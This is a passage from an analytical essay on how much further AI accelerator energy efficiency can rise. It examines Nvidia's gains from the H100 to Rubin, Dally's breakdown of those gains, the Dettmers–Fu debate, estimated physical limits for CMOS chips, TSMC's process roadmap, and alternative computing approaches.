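The figures are therefore ordinary ratios of rated speed to rated power, with Rubin at its higher setting. The gain was 81% from the A100 to the H100, then 47%, then 83%, so the gains don't show a steady acceleration. gu-log reports one based only on the last two figures. The 83% also depends heavily on the number format, since the same calculation in FP16 gives a loss of 17%.

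### Why matrix instructions save energy

Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. These steps can use far more energy than the multiplication. In 2014, the engineer Mark Horowitz published estimates of how much energy basic operations use on a chip made with a 45-nanometre process. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, used these estimates in a 2023 talk, *Hardware for Deep Learning*.

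| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Add two 32-bit whole numbers | 0.1 |
| Multiply two 8-bit whole numbers | 0.2 |
| Add two FP16 numbers | 0.4 |
| Multiply two FP16 numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two FP32 numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 32 bits from a small memory on the chip | 5 |
| Read 32 bits from memory outside the chip | 640 |

Modern processes use less energy for all of these, but the comparison between them still explains the design of AI chips. Multiplying two FP16 numbers and adding the product to a total takes 1.1 + 0.4 = 1.5 picojoules. Dally estimates that fetching and decoding the instruction and fetching its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, or 20 times as much. The GPU therefore uses 31.5 picojoules for two useful operations, or almost 16 each.

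Nvidia's first tensor cores perform 64 multiply-and-add steps, or 128 operations, with a single instruction. The arithmetic takes 110 picojoules and the overhead is still 30. That makes 140 picojoules in total, or 1.1 per operation, about 14 times less than before. The saving comes from spreading one instruction's overhead over 64 times as many operations, not from arithmetic that uses less energy.

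Dally gives the overhead as 2,000% for the single multiply-and-add, 22% for the first matrix instruction and 16% for a later one that works on 8-bit whole numbers. These percentages are not quite comparable, because the 2,000% is overhead divided by arithmetic, while the two lower figures are close to overhead as a share of the total. The lower two would be 27% and 19% if measured like the first.

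Little of this gain is left. In a *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture (2026), Dally put the overhead in current GPUs at about 11%. Eliminating it would raise operations per joule by only about 12%.

Larger matrices also save energy on fetching data. When a chip multiplies two n-by-n matrices, it uses each input number n times, so doubling n halves the number of fetches per operation. Patel and colleagues believe that Nvidia went from 32-by-32 units in the H100's generation to 64-by-64 units in the B200's, while Google's TPUs use 256-by-256 units. Larger units are harder to program, and a manufacturing defect in one forces the chipmaker to disable a bigger piece of the chip.

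### Checking Dally's account of a thousandfold gain

Dally also explained in the 2023 talk how Nvidia had made its GPUs about 1,000 times as fast at AI inference in ten years. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), Dally extended the account to the B200 and a 5,000-fold gain in 12 years.

| Source of the gain | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
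| Matrix instructions and similar | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Second die | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The products match the totals, and so do the speeds in Dally's charts. The K20X of 2012 could perform 3.94 trillion operations per second and the H100 4,000 trillion, or 1,015 times as many. But the K20X's figure is for FP32, while the H100's is for sparse 8-bit arithmetic. With dense 8-bit arithmetic, the H100 is only about 500 times as fast as the K20X.

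Dally may have calculated the factor for matrix instructions by dividing the total gain of 1,000 by the other three factors. That division gives exactly 12.5, and Dally shows no separate calculation. The factor is still plausible, because Horowitz's energy figures give about 14.

Dally attributes the gain from smaller number formats to how multiplication works. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so halving the digits in both cuts the work to a quarter. In Horowitz's table, going from FP32 to FP16 reduces the energy of a multiplication 3.4-fold, a little less than the fourfold reduction this rule predicts. Dally counts two halvings, from 32 bits to 8, as a 16-fold gain. The third halving, from 8 bits to 4, adds only a factor of 2, the same as in Nvidia's rated speeds.

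A larger problem is that the breakdown leaves out power. Dally's 2024 slides show a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, so a 5,000-fold gain in speed means that power rose fourfold. The factors other than the second die multiply to 2,400, almost twice the efficiency gain, so at least one of them must overstate the gain in work per joule. Sparsity is a likely candidate, because few developers use it.

The breakdown is still useful for deciding which gains to extrapolate. Only the manufacturing process has improved steadily, and its threefold gain over 12 years works out to less than 10% a year. The other gains in Dally's table came from changes that Nvidia made once or a few times.

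### Which gains Nvidia can repeat

Each new manufacturing process brings another small gain. In the Singapore lecture, Dally pointed out that the spacing of a chip's wires fell by slightly less than a factor of three between the "28 nanometres" and "4 nanometres" processes, although the names suggest a sevenfold shrink. The shrink has also become uneven. Patel and colleagues report that moving from Nvidia's 4-nanometre process to 3 nanometres packs logic circuits much more densely but hardly shrinks on-chip memory.

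Nvidia can keep adding dies to a package, and plans to put four processor dies in Rubin Ultra. This makes each package faster without improving the individual dies. Dally said Nvidia "kind of cheated a little bit" by counting the B200's two dies as one GPU. If a forecast of total computing power already includes the extra silicon and electricity, it should not count this gain again.

Putting dies and memory closer together saves some energy. In Horowitz's table, reading 32 bits from outside the chip takes more than 400 times as much energy as an FP16 multiply-and-add. John Hennessy reports in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026) that high-bandwidth memory uses about a quarter as much power per access as ordinary memory modules. Nvidia has used this kind of memory since 2016, so the trend already includes the initial saving.

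Faster links between packages raise utilisation but don't change rated speed. Nvidia went from linking 8 GPUs to linking 72, and in 2025 it planned to link 144 packages in its Rubin Ultra racks. Linking more packages helps less once the group can hold a whole model and serve many users together.

Sparsity has produced a smaller gain than its factor of 2 suggests, because few developers force half of a model's weights to zero. Rubin also applies the same pattern to the intermediate results that a model produces as it runs. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that it keeps two of every four values and drops the others. Developers do not have to retrain the model, but dropping values that are not exactly zero can introduce errors.

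Nvidia says the errors are small. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the company showed benchmark results in August 2026 in which sparse models performed about as well as dense ones, and said most models needed no changes. If developers turn the feature on, they will finally get a gain Nvidia has advertised since 2020. This pattern can at most double speed. Dally has suggested keeping fewer than half the values, which would allow a larger gain but risk more accuracy loss.

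### Why going below 4 bits helps less

A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, but two techniques help language models work with such numbers. The first is to give each small group of numbers its own scale. In NVFP4, 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the total storage to 4.5 bits per number. The second is clipping, in which developers limit the range and accept large errors on a few extreme values to represent all the others more finely. Dally says that these techniques together make NVFP4 about as accurate as a 6-bit format.

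By 2026 developers were using FP4 for parts of large models. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, uses FP4 for its expert sub-networks and FP8 for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to others. An investors' article, *DeepSeek V4 and the FP4 Inflection Point*, describes DeepSeek V4 as one of the first frontier models trained in a mixture of the two formats. Training is harder than inference at low precision because it consists of many tiny adjustments, which rounding can erase.

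Accuracy falls quickly below 4 bits, since 3 bits allow only eight values and 2 bits only four. Spacing the values better can help. In Dally's slides, the worst-case rounding error with 4 bits is 33% for whole numbers, 13% for floating-point numbers and 9% for a logarithmic scale. But better spacing is also a one-off gain, and there is little room for it with only four values.

The energy savings also shrink. A matrix multiplication adds up many products, and the running total needs more bits than the inputs do. Horowitz's figures allow a rough estimate, assuming 32-bit totals and multiplication energy that falls with the square of the number of bits:

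8-bit inputs: 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 picojoules

4-bit inputs: 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 picojoules

2-bit inputs: 0.0125 + 0.1 = 0.1125 picojoules

Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the energy, but going from 4 to 2 saves only a quarter. Below 4 bits, most of the energy goes into addition, and shorter inputs don't reduce the energy addition uses.

Rubin does have a 3-bit mode that fits this pattern. Each weight is a 3-bit label that points to one of eight 8-bit values, and a block of 512 weights shares the list of values. Including that list, storage comes to 3.125 bits per weight. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 1,090 gigabytes, compared with 1,490 in a common 4-bit format. However, Rubin looks up the 8-bit values and multiplies them in FP8, at half its FP4 speed. The mode therefore helps when memory is the bottleneck but doesn't raise peak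 arithmetic speed.

### Dettmers's case that GPUs have stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, developed widely used methods for running models with fewer bits. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully". In his view, performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and Nvidia has since relied on features it can add only once: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, hardware that moves blocks of data in the background, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. He does not quantify how much each feature or generation contributed.

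Dettmers also argues that adding arithmetic units achieves little if memory cannot supply them with data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but moving data still takes a lot of resources. He also draws on his own research into low-precision formats, which identified the best ways to represent numbers with a given number of bits. He concludes that any further change will trade memory use against computing efficiency. He expects some progress from better memory and packaging, and thinks improvements to whole racks will run out in 2026 or 2027.

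Dettmers then turns to AI progress, arguing that steady improvement in any field requires exponentially growing resources. While GPUs were improving exponentially, developers could meet that requirement at roughly linear cost. Without better GPUs, the cost has to grow exponentially. In December 2025 he predicted that scaling would become physically infeasible in one or two years.

His conclusion that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will not happen depends on two further claims. The first is that AGI must be able to do physical work, and that the training data for this are too expensive to collect. The second is that a very capable AI could not rapidly improve itself, because chips, model designs and the software that runs them are already near their limits.

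Hennessy, a computer architect at Stanford, made a milder version of the hardware argument in January 2026. He said the easy gains from specialized chips were "largely harvested" and called for new algorithms, models, chip designs and manufacturing technology together. Dally was more optimistic in 2024, when he expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware another ten times more efficient.

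A small test chip from Nvidia performs 95.6 trillion operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about five times as many as Rubin at its lower power setting. But half its inputs are zeros, and it has no high-bandwidth memory or links to power. It reaches that efficiency at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its voltage range, where it runs at 152 megahertz. Its top speed is 1,760 megahertz, so matching its top-speed output at the lowest voltage would take more than ten times the silicon.

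### Fu's reply

Dan Fu leads the team that writes low-level GPU programs at the cloud company Together AI. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his reply to Dettmers, published the same month. Fu accepts that physical limits exist but argues that AI systems are far from them, because developers waste most of the computing power they have. Recent training runs often achieved only about 20% utilisation, and inference was often below 10%. Better software, and chips and models designed to suit each other, could recover much of the unused capacity.

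Fu also argued that the models available in late 2025 could not show what newer chips made possible, because they had been trained on older hardware. Clusters of more than 100,000 latest-generation GPUs had yet to produce models. The two researchers discussed their disagreement in January 2026 on *The End of GPU Scaling?*, an episode of The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck. Dettmers again stressed the burden of moving data, while Fu stressed the performance left unused.

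The 20% figure depends on which peak speed it is measured against. Together AI gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example, but Baobao Algorithm Notes' *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?* calculates about 37% utilisation for the same model. The two figures would nearly agree if Together AI's were relative to the GPU's peak FP8 speed and the other were relative to its peak FP16 speed, which is half as fast.

Raising utilisation from 20% to 60% would triple the useful output of existing chips without new silicon. That equals about four years of efficiency growth at 30% a year. Electricity use would rise somewhat, since busy chips draw more power than idle ones. But utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so this is another one-off gain.

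Inference is harder to improve because slow memory leaves arithmetic units idle when a GPU generates text for only a few users. Low utilisation in inference is therefore partly evidence for Dettmers's point that extra arithmetic is useless without faster memory.

### Testing both arguments against Rubin

Dettmers is largely right about the past. In Dally's breakdown, almost all of the 5,000-fold gain came from changes Nvidia cannot repeat many times. In FP16, without gains from shorter number formats or wider tensor cores, Rubin does at best 7% more work per joule than the B200.

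The result is similar for cost. Ibarra and colleagues put the total cost of owning and running a Rubin GPU at $3.57 an hour, compared with $1.84 for a B200 in Nvidia's large racks. At those costs, Rubin delivers about 18% less FP16 computing power per dollar than the B200.

GPUs are still improving, however, in the number formats that developers increasingly use. Nvidia's Rubin does 1.8 to 2.3 times as many dense FP8 operations per joule as the B200, and about 1.8 times as many per dollar. Nvidia achieved this by doubling the width of the tensor cores, without reducing the number of bits per number. It may be able to widen them again, but only if memory can keep up.

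Measurements of whole systems also show a gain. The cloud company CoreWeave tested a pre-production Rubin rack on the model DeepSeek R1 and reported ten times as many tokens per megawatt as in 2025 results for a rack of B200s. Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin with B300 racks running the software of July 2026. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as many at 200. The twofold gain is close to the difference in the chips' specifications, since Rubin has 1.4 to 1.8 times the B300's FP4 speed per watt and a similar advantage in memory bandwidth per watt.

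The lead has shrunk from tenfold, which supports Fu. Part of the drop reflects the B300's better hardware, but part came from a year of software improvements on chips that customers already owned. Rubin's software was still immature in July, and developers will need time to exploit its 3-bit and sparse modes.

FP4 also fits Fu's argument that models lag behind hardware. Nvidia released its first GPU with FP4 arithmetic in 2024, and DeepSeek V4, one of the first frontier models trained partly in that format, came out two years later. A slowdown in chips would also take time to show up in models, so recent progress in AI is weak evidence about whether chip improvement has slowed.

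Dettmers's argument is weakest where it moves from GPUs to AI progress as a whole. Most of the recent growth in computing power came from extra electricity, so OpenAI's computing power would still have roughly tripled each year with no improvement in efficiency. Dettmers is right that such growth becomes more expensive without better chips. Whether it becomes infeasible within a year or two depends on how fast companies can build chip factories and power supplies, and his essay doesn't estimate this.

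## How to estimate how much energy efficiency can still rise

A conventional chip turns energy into heat every time it switches a transistor or sends a signal down a wire. Both losses have a physical minimum, which limits how many operations the chip can perform per joule. Ho and colleagues estimated this limit for CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all digital chips. Their central estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100, but it could easily be five times too high or too low.

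The team considered 4-bit operations, since shorter numbers take less energy, on a chip at 300 kelvin (27 °C). The calculation adds two losses:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (energy per wire × number of wires)

energy per wire = capacitance per unit of length × length × voltage²

### Energy per switch

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This minimum, called Landauer's limit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. Ho and colleagues use 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is k_B T without the factor of ln 2, but the difference hardly matters for an estimate meant to be accurate within a factor of ten.

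A reliable switch needs much more energy than Landauer's limit. An energy barrier holds each bit in place, and random thermal motion sometimes carries the bit over it. The probability is roughly e^(−E/k_BT), where E is the height of the barrier. At Landauer's limit it is one half, so the bit stores nothing. At 30 k_BT it is about 10⁻¹³. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second, so this would still allow millions of errors every second. At 100 k_BT, errors would practically never happen.

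Ho and colleagues therefore set a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives a floor within this range, about 100 k_BT or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and adds that neural networks could go lower because they tolerate some errors. The lowest value that Ho and colleagues list for switching a modern logic gate is 10⁻¹⁶ joules, 100 times the top of their range.

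### Switches per operation

A simple circuit for multiplying two 4-bit whole numbers has 16 AND gates of 6 transistors each, 8 full adders of 28 and 4 half adders of 12, for a total of 368 transistors. The team lowered this to 300 because engineers can use fewer transistors when they design the circuit as a whole. Typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each clock tick, so the minimum is 30 transistor switches per operation.

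Real chips have far more circuitry than the arithmetic alone requires. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it completes per clock tick. If a third of them serve FP16 arithmetic, that is about 49,000, while a 16-bit multiplier should need only about 4,800. Control circuits and other overheads would then multiply the count by about ten. Ho and colleagues set their upper bound at 3,000 switches by multiplying 300 transistors by ten, with no allowance for idle ones.

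The lower bound of 30 switches is optimistic because it covers only multiplication. Adding the product to a 32-bit running total would take another 32 full adders, or about 900 transistors. The multiplication and addition would then average 600 transistors and 60 switches per operation.

### Wires and leakage

Each switch also charges at least one wire, and the chip loses that energy as heat when the wire discharges. The ranges for all the quantities are:

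| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (farads per metre) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Average wire length (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 |
| Supply voltage (volts) | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The high value for capacitance is today's value, which did not change between 2007 and 2022. Thinner wires have slightly less capacitance but much more resistance, which slows the signal. Better insulation between wires could reduce capacitance at most fourfold, so the tenfold reduction in the table is generous.

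The team estimated wire length by working backwards from the H100's power use. This gave about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, five times the 48-nanometre spacing of transistor gates in a leading process. They kept this ratio and assumed the spacing could shrink to somewhere between 38 and 2.5 nanometres. The upper figure is an industry roadmap's projection for 2037, and the lower is about five times the width of silicon's repeating crystal unit.

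Voltage matters most because switching energy rises with its square. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage it passes only four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the saving. In studies of actual circuits, energy use was lowest at about 0.2 volts. Below that, circuits become so slow that more current leaks away during each operation. According to another cited analysis, practical chips need at least 0.5 volts.

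Multiplying these ranges gives between 2.4 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule if wires were the only source of energy loss. The paper prints the upper figure as 1.3 × 10¹⁸, apparently by mistake, since its discussion of leakage uses 10¹⁹.

Ho and colleagues left out leakage because it would waste only about 0.01 watts in an H100, based on measurements of newer transistors. These have a thin fin of silicon with the gate wrapped around it, which controls the current much better than the older flat design. If each of the H100's transistors leaked 10 billionths of an ampere, as flat ones did, the chip would lose 520 watts even when idle. Leaving leakage out is safe only if the voltage stays fairly high. A chip running at 0.1 volts would need a very low threshold voltage, which would greatly increase leakage.

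### The combined estimate

On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range is 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation for switching and 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for wires. The sum corresponds to 9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from all the ranges many times, allowing for correlations between them. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or 0.21 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per operation. This efficiency is lower than the simple midpoint because the larger loss in each draw mostly determines the sum. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a two-thirds chance that the limit lies between 0.9 × 10¹⁵ and 24 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

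The estimate depends on large reductions in voltage. With every other quantity at its midpoint, keeping the supply voltage at 0.65 volts would lower the estimate from 9.3 × 10¹⁵ to 2.3 × 10¹⁵.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a much more pessimistic limit for CMOS, a minimum of around 100 femtojoules per operation. It cites Ho and colleagues as one of its sources, but their figure is almost 500 times lower. Nvidia's Rubin already uses only 51 to 66 femtojoules per 4-bit operation at its rated speed, so 100 femtojoules cannot be the minimum for this format.

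### Headroom above a current chip

The H100 has no FP4 hardware, so Ho and colleagues converted their limit to FP16 to compare the two. They assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. Their limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule then becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹².

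Rubin has FP4 hardware, so its dense FP4 speed and rated power allow a direct comparison.

| | H100, FP16 | Rubin, FP16 | Rubin, FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per joule | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² | 15 to 19 × 10¹² |
| Estimated limit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Headroom | 207 | 130 to 170 | 240 to 310 |

Rubin appears to have more headroom in FP4 than the older H100 had in FP16 because actual chips gain less from short numbers than the square rule predicts. Under that rule, a chip would be 16 times as fast in FP4 as in FP16, but Rubin is 8.75 times as fast and the B200 only four times. In the FP16 columns, which compare Rubin and the H100 on the same terms, Rubin has slightly less headroom.

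Efficiency can rise slightly more for a whole data centre. Nvidia rates a 100-megawatt site of Rubin GPUs at 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for FP4 training. That is 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, counting the energy used for cooling and networking, and the limit is about 340 times higher.

But most of this gain is impossible unless memory also becomes more efficient. The estimate includes the short wires around the arithmetic units but not fetching data from memory outside the chip, which takes about 5 picojoules (5,000 femtojoules) per bit in Ho and colleagues' survey. At peak FP4 speed and full memory bandwidth, Rubin performs about 230 operations for each bit it fetches, so memory would add 22 femtojoules to every operation. Even if the arithmetic took no energy, a chip with this ratio could do only two to three times as many operations per joule as Rubin. If fetching a bit took a quarter of that energy,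 in line with Hennessy's figure for high-bandwidth memory, the limit would be roughly ten times Rubin's efficiency.

### How many years the headroom could last

The number of years until efficiency reaches the limit is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the headroom. The table uses Rubin's FP4 efficiency at 1,800 watts and varies the limit by one standard deviation.

| Limit (operations per joule) | Headroom | Years if efficiency doubles every 2 years | Years if it doubles every 3 years |
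|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 × 10¹⁵ | 48 | 11 | 17 |
| 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 240 | 16 | 24 |
| 24 × 10¹⁵ | 1,200 | 20 | 31 |

On the central estimate, efficiency would reach the limit in about 2042 or 2050. These dates assume that efficiency improves at a steady pace until then, which is unlikely. Much of the recent improvement came from shorter numbers and wider tensor cores, and the manufacturing process improves more slowly. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's GPUs, expects its processes to become 4.2 times as power-efficient between 2018 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14*. That is 15% a year, or a doubling every 4.8 years. At this pace, efficiency would take 38 years to reach the limit on the central estimate.

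Cost will also slow progress, because saving energy by lowering the voltage takes more silicon for the same output. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 which cost $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. At those prices, buying twice as many chips to halve the electricity bill would lose money. Buying the extra chips makes more sense for a company that has money for them but cannot get more power.

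The 2022 industry roadmap that the team used is far less optimistic about wires than their central estimate. It projects no fall in capacitance per unit of length for 15 years, a gate spacing of 38 nanometres in 2037, and a supply of 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. Together these changes would cut the energy needed to charge a typical wire by a factor of only 1.7. If wires improve no further than this, switching energy stays at the top of its range, and each operation takes 300 switches, then the limit is 2.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, or 12 to 15 times Rubin's efficiency. A forecast of a roughly tenfold gain by the late 2030s is therefore easier to defend than one of a 200-fold gain.

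### An older forecast of a plateau

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* covers speed and transistor size instead of energy, using a model fitted to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Two variables explained 95% of the variation in speed: the number of cores (small arithmetic units that work in parallel) and the process size (the "7 nanometres" in a manufacturing process's name). In the model, doubling the cores made a GPU 1.9 times as fast, and halving the process size made it 1.3 times as fast.

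Epoch AI then extended both trends until they reached a limit. It assumed that transistors could not shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, close to the size of a silicon atom, and would probably stop shrinking somewhat before that. Designers could then still add cores by using fewer transistors per core, down to roughly the lowest number per core in past GPUs. The median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033, respectively. Using this model, Epoch AI predicted that the fastest GPUs would stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32 without tensor cores.

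By Nvidia's ratings, the H100 reaches 0.67 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on this measure and Rubin about 1.3 × 10¹⁴, so Rubin has just entered the predicted range. The model's trend for top GPUs, a doubling every 2.7 years, implied a 2.8-fold gain in the four years between them, but the actual gain was about 1.9-fold. All of that gain came from Rubin's second die, as speed per die has not increased since 2022.

This apparent early plateau in ordinary FP32 speed comes mainly from Nvidia using the transistors for tensor cores, which the forecast left out. Rubin's tensor cores are about 30 times as fast in FP16 as its ordinary units are in FP32, so the forecast would have been badly wrong as a prediction of AI computing power. Transistors are also still far larger than an atom. The gates in a "3-nanometre" process are 48 nanometres apart, so extrapolating process names towards 0.7 nanometres is a poor way to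 estimate when physical shrinking must end.

The forecast also did not account for stacking dies. One analysis that Epoch AI cites projects a further 20- to 100-fold increase in transistor density, with the higher figure possible only if stacking works well.

### What TSMC has announced through 2029

Manufacturers' plans are a better guide to the next few years than physical limits are. The table combines figures from TSMC's technology page, an April press release on its newest processes (TSMC, 2026), and IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report on the roadmap TSMC presented in Munich in November. N2 and A16 stand for "2 nanometres" and "16 ångströms", and letters such as P and U mark improved versions.

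| Process | Status in late 2026 | Stated improvement |
|---|---|---|
| N2 and N2P | N2 in volume production since 2025 | N2P uses 36% less power than N3E |
| A16 | Ready for production, first chips due about late 2027 | 15–20% less power than N2P |
| N2U | Announced for 2028 | 8–10% less power than N2P |
| A14 | Announced for 2028 | Up to 30% less power than N2, or 23% less than N2P |
| A13 | Announced for 2029 | 6% less area than A14 |
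| A12 | Announced for 2029 | 2.3 times the energy efficiency of N3P |

These power savings assume the chip runs at the same speed. A designer can choose higher speed instead, but can't get the full gain in both. N2P, for example, offers either 36% less power or 18% more speed.

Even N2 brought in only 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC's results, compared with 30% for its 3-nanometre processes, which Rubin uses. A16 is further behind. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*, the TSMC executive Kevin Zhang says the process will be ready in 2026 but volume production will probably begin in 2027, depending on customers. IT之家 puts the start slightly earlier, around the end of 2026. Nvidia is reportedly the first customer and plans to use A16 for its Feynman GPUs.

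Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* that TSMC has released version 0.9 of the A14 design kit, so customers can start designing chips for the process. The processes due in 2029 are less certain.

Moving from N3E to A16 would give 1.8 to 2 times as many operations per joule. If A12 enters production in 2029 and Nvidia sells GPUs made with it in 2030, process improvements will have raised efficiency by a factor of up to 2.3 in the four years after Rubin, or 23% a year. That is faster than TSMC's average for the decade, but it assumes that Nvidia uses the whole gain to lower power. It also applies only to the logic circuits, since a new logic process does little to reduce the energy used by memory and links. To sustain 30% a year, Nvidia would also have to keep improving its designs.

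### Power delivery, stacking, memory and optical links

Part of A16's gain comes from delivering power through the back of the chip. Chips have traditionally carried power and signals through the same layers of wiring above the transistors. The power passes through many thin wires, which lowers its voltage, so the supply voltage must start higher. Delivering power from the back reduces this loss and frees space on the front for signals. IT之家 reports that the extra design work is worthwhile mainly for large, power-hungry chips, which at present means AI chips. Intel already uses this method in production for its Panther Lake processors, made on its 18A process, according to the hardware news site Wccftech, but no TSMC customer has yet released a chip that uses it.

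Stacking dies shortens the wires between them, which saves energy on moving data but not on arithmetic. TSMC already offers stacking, and AMD has sold accelerators with stacked dies since 2023. TSMC plans to stack one A14 die on another in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as in stacks of N2 dies. Stacking also puts two sources of heat under the same area of cooling, so designers cannot simply stack dies that each run at full power.

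Keeping data on the processor die avoids most accesses to external memory. According to Wccftech, Nvidia's Groq 3 chip has 500 megabytes of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, almost eight times that of Rubin's much larger external memory. This suits generating answers, where bandwidth is the main limit. But each chip's memory is so small that Kimi K3 in a common 4-bit format would need about 3,000 of them to hold its weights.

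Optical links save energy when carrying data between chips and racks. Data centres already send data through glass fibres, but the part that converts electrical signals to light usually plugs into the edge of a circuit board. The electrical signal must first cross the board through copper, which takes energy. TSMC can now put the converter inside the chip package, and says this doubles power efficiency compared with a pluggable version. TSMC planned to start production in 2026, and Nvidia's first network switch built this way is in full production. The saving across a whole site is modest. If these links used 10% of a site's electricity, doubling their efficiency would cut the site's total use by 5%.

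### What could pass the limit

At Ho and colleagues' central estimate, one 4-bit operation would still use about 74,000 times Landauer's limit for a single bit. Other kinds of computers could therefore be far more efficient in principle. The team excluded chips that recover their switching energy, compute with analog signals or light, or perform arithmetic inside the memory.

Many proposals for new devices do not aim to beat the CMOS limit. *Predictive first-principles simulations* gives a target range of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for devices beyond digital CMOS. Rubin's rated 4-bit arithmetic already falls within that range, and even the lower end is five times Ho and colleagues' minimum for CMOS.

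The human brain doesn't clearly show that the limit can be beaten either. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that current AI systems achieve 10¹² operations per joule in sustained use and that the brain is roughly 30 to 3,000 times as energy-efficient. That puts the brain at 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, below the central estimate for CMOS, although brain activity and 4-bit arithmetic are hard to compare.

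**Reversible computing** aims to recover most of the energy a chip normally loses when it switches. Landauer's limit applies only when a computer destroys information. An AND gate does so, because an output of 0 does not reveal which inputs produced it. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards, and it charges its wires gradually so that most of the energy can flow back to the supply. The loss per operation is roughly inversely proportional to the time taken, so running ten times slower cuts it to about a tenth but requires ten times as many circuits for the same output. The startup Vaire Computing reported in 2025 that a small test chip had achieved a net saving with this approach, though by less than a factor of two. Besides the extra silicon, large-scale use would require efficient circuits to store and return the energy, and new chip design tools.

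**Analog computing** stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device. Applying a voltage to the device multiplies the voltage by the weight, producing a current. These currents add up where wires meet, and the weights stay in place. In 2023, IBM researchers demonstrated a speech-recognition chip with 35 million such devices that performed up to 12.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. This is a strong result for an old 14-nanometre process, but Rubin's rated efficiency is 7.6 to 9.7 × 10¹² operations per joule in FP8 and higher in FP4. Analog signals are also noisy, the stored weights drift over time, and converting the results to digital form uses much of the energy saved.

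**Optical computing** multiplies numbers by changing the brightness or phase of light. Researchers at Cornell showed in 2022 that an optical neural network could recognize handwritten digits with about 90% accuracy using less than one photon per multiplication, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of light. That is almost 1,000 times less than the estimated CMOS minimum, but it excludes the energy used by the electronics that create and read the signals. A more complete processor from the company Lightmatter, described in 2025, performed 0.8 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule (65.5 × 10¹² per second on about 80 watts), less than half of what Rubin achieves in FP16. Light is also hard to store, and optical components are many times larger than transistors.

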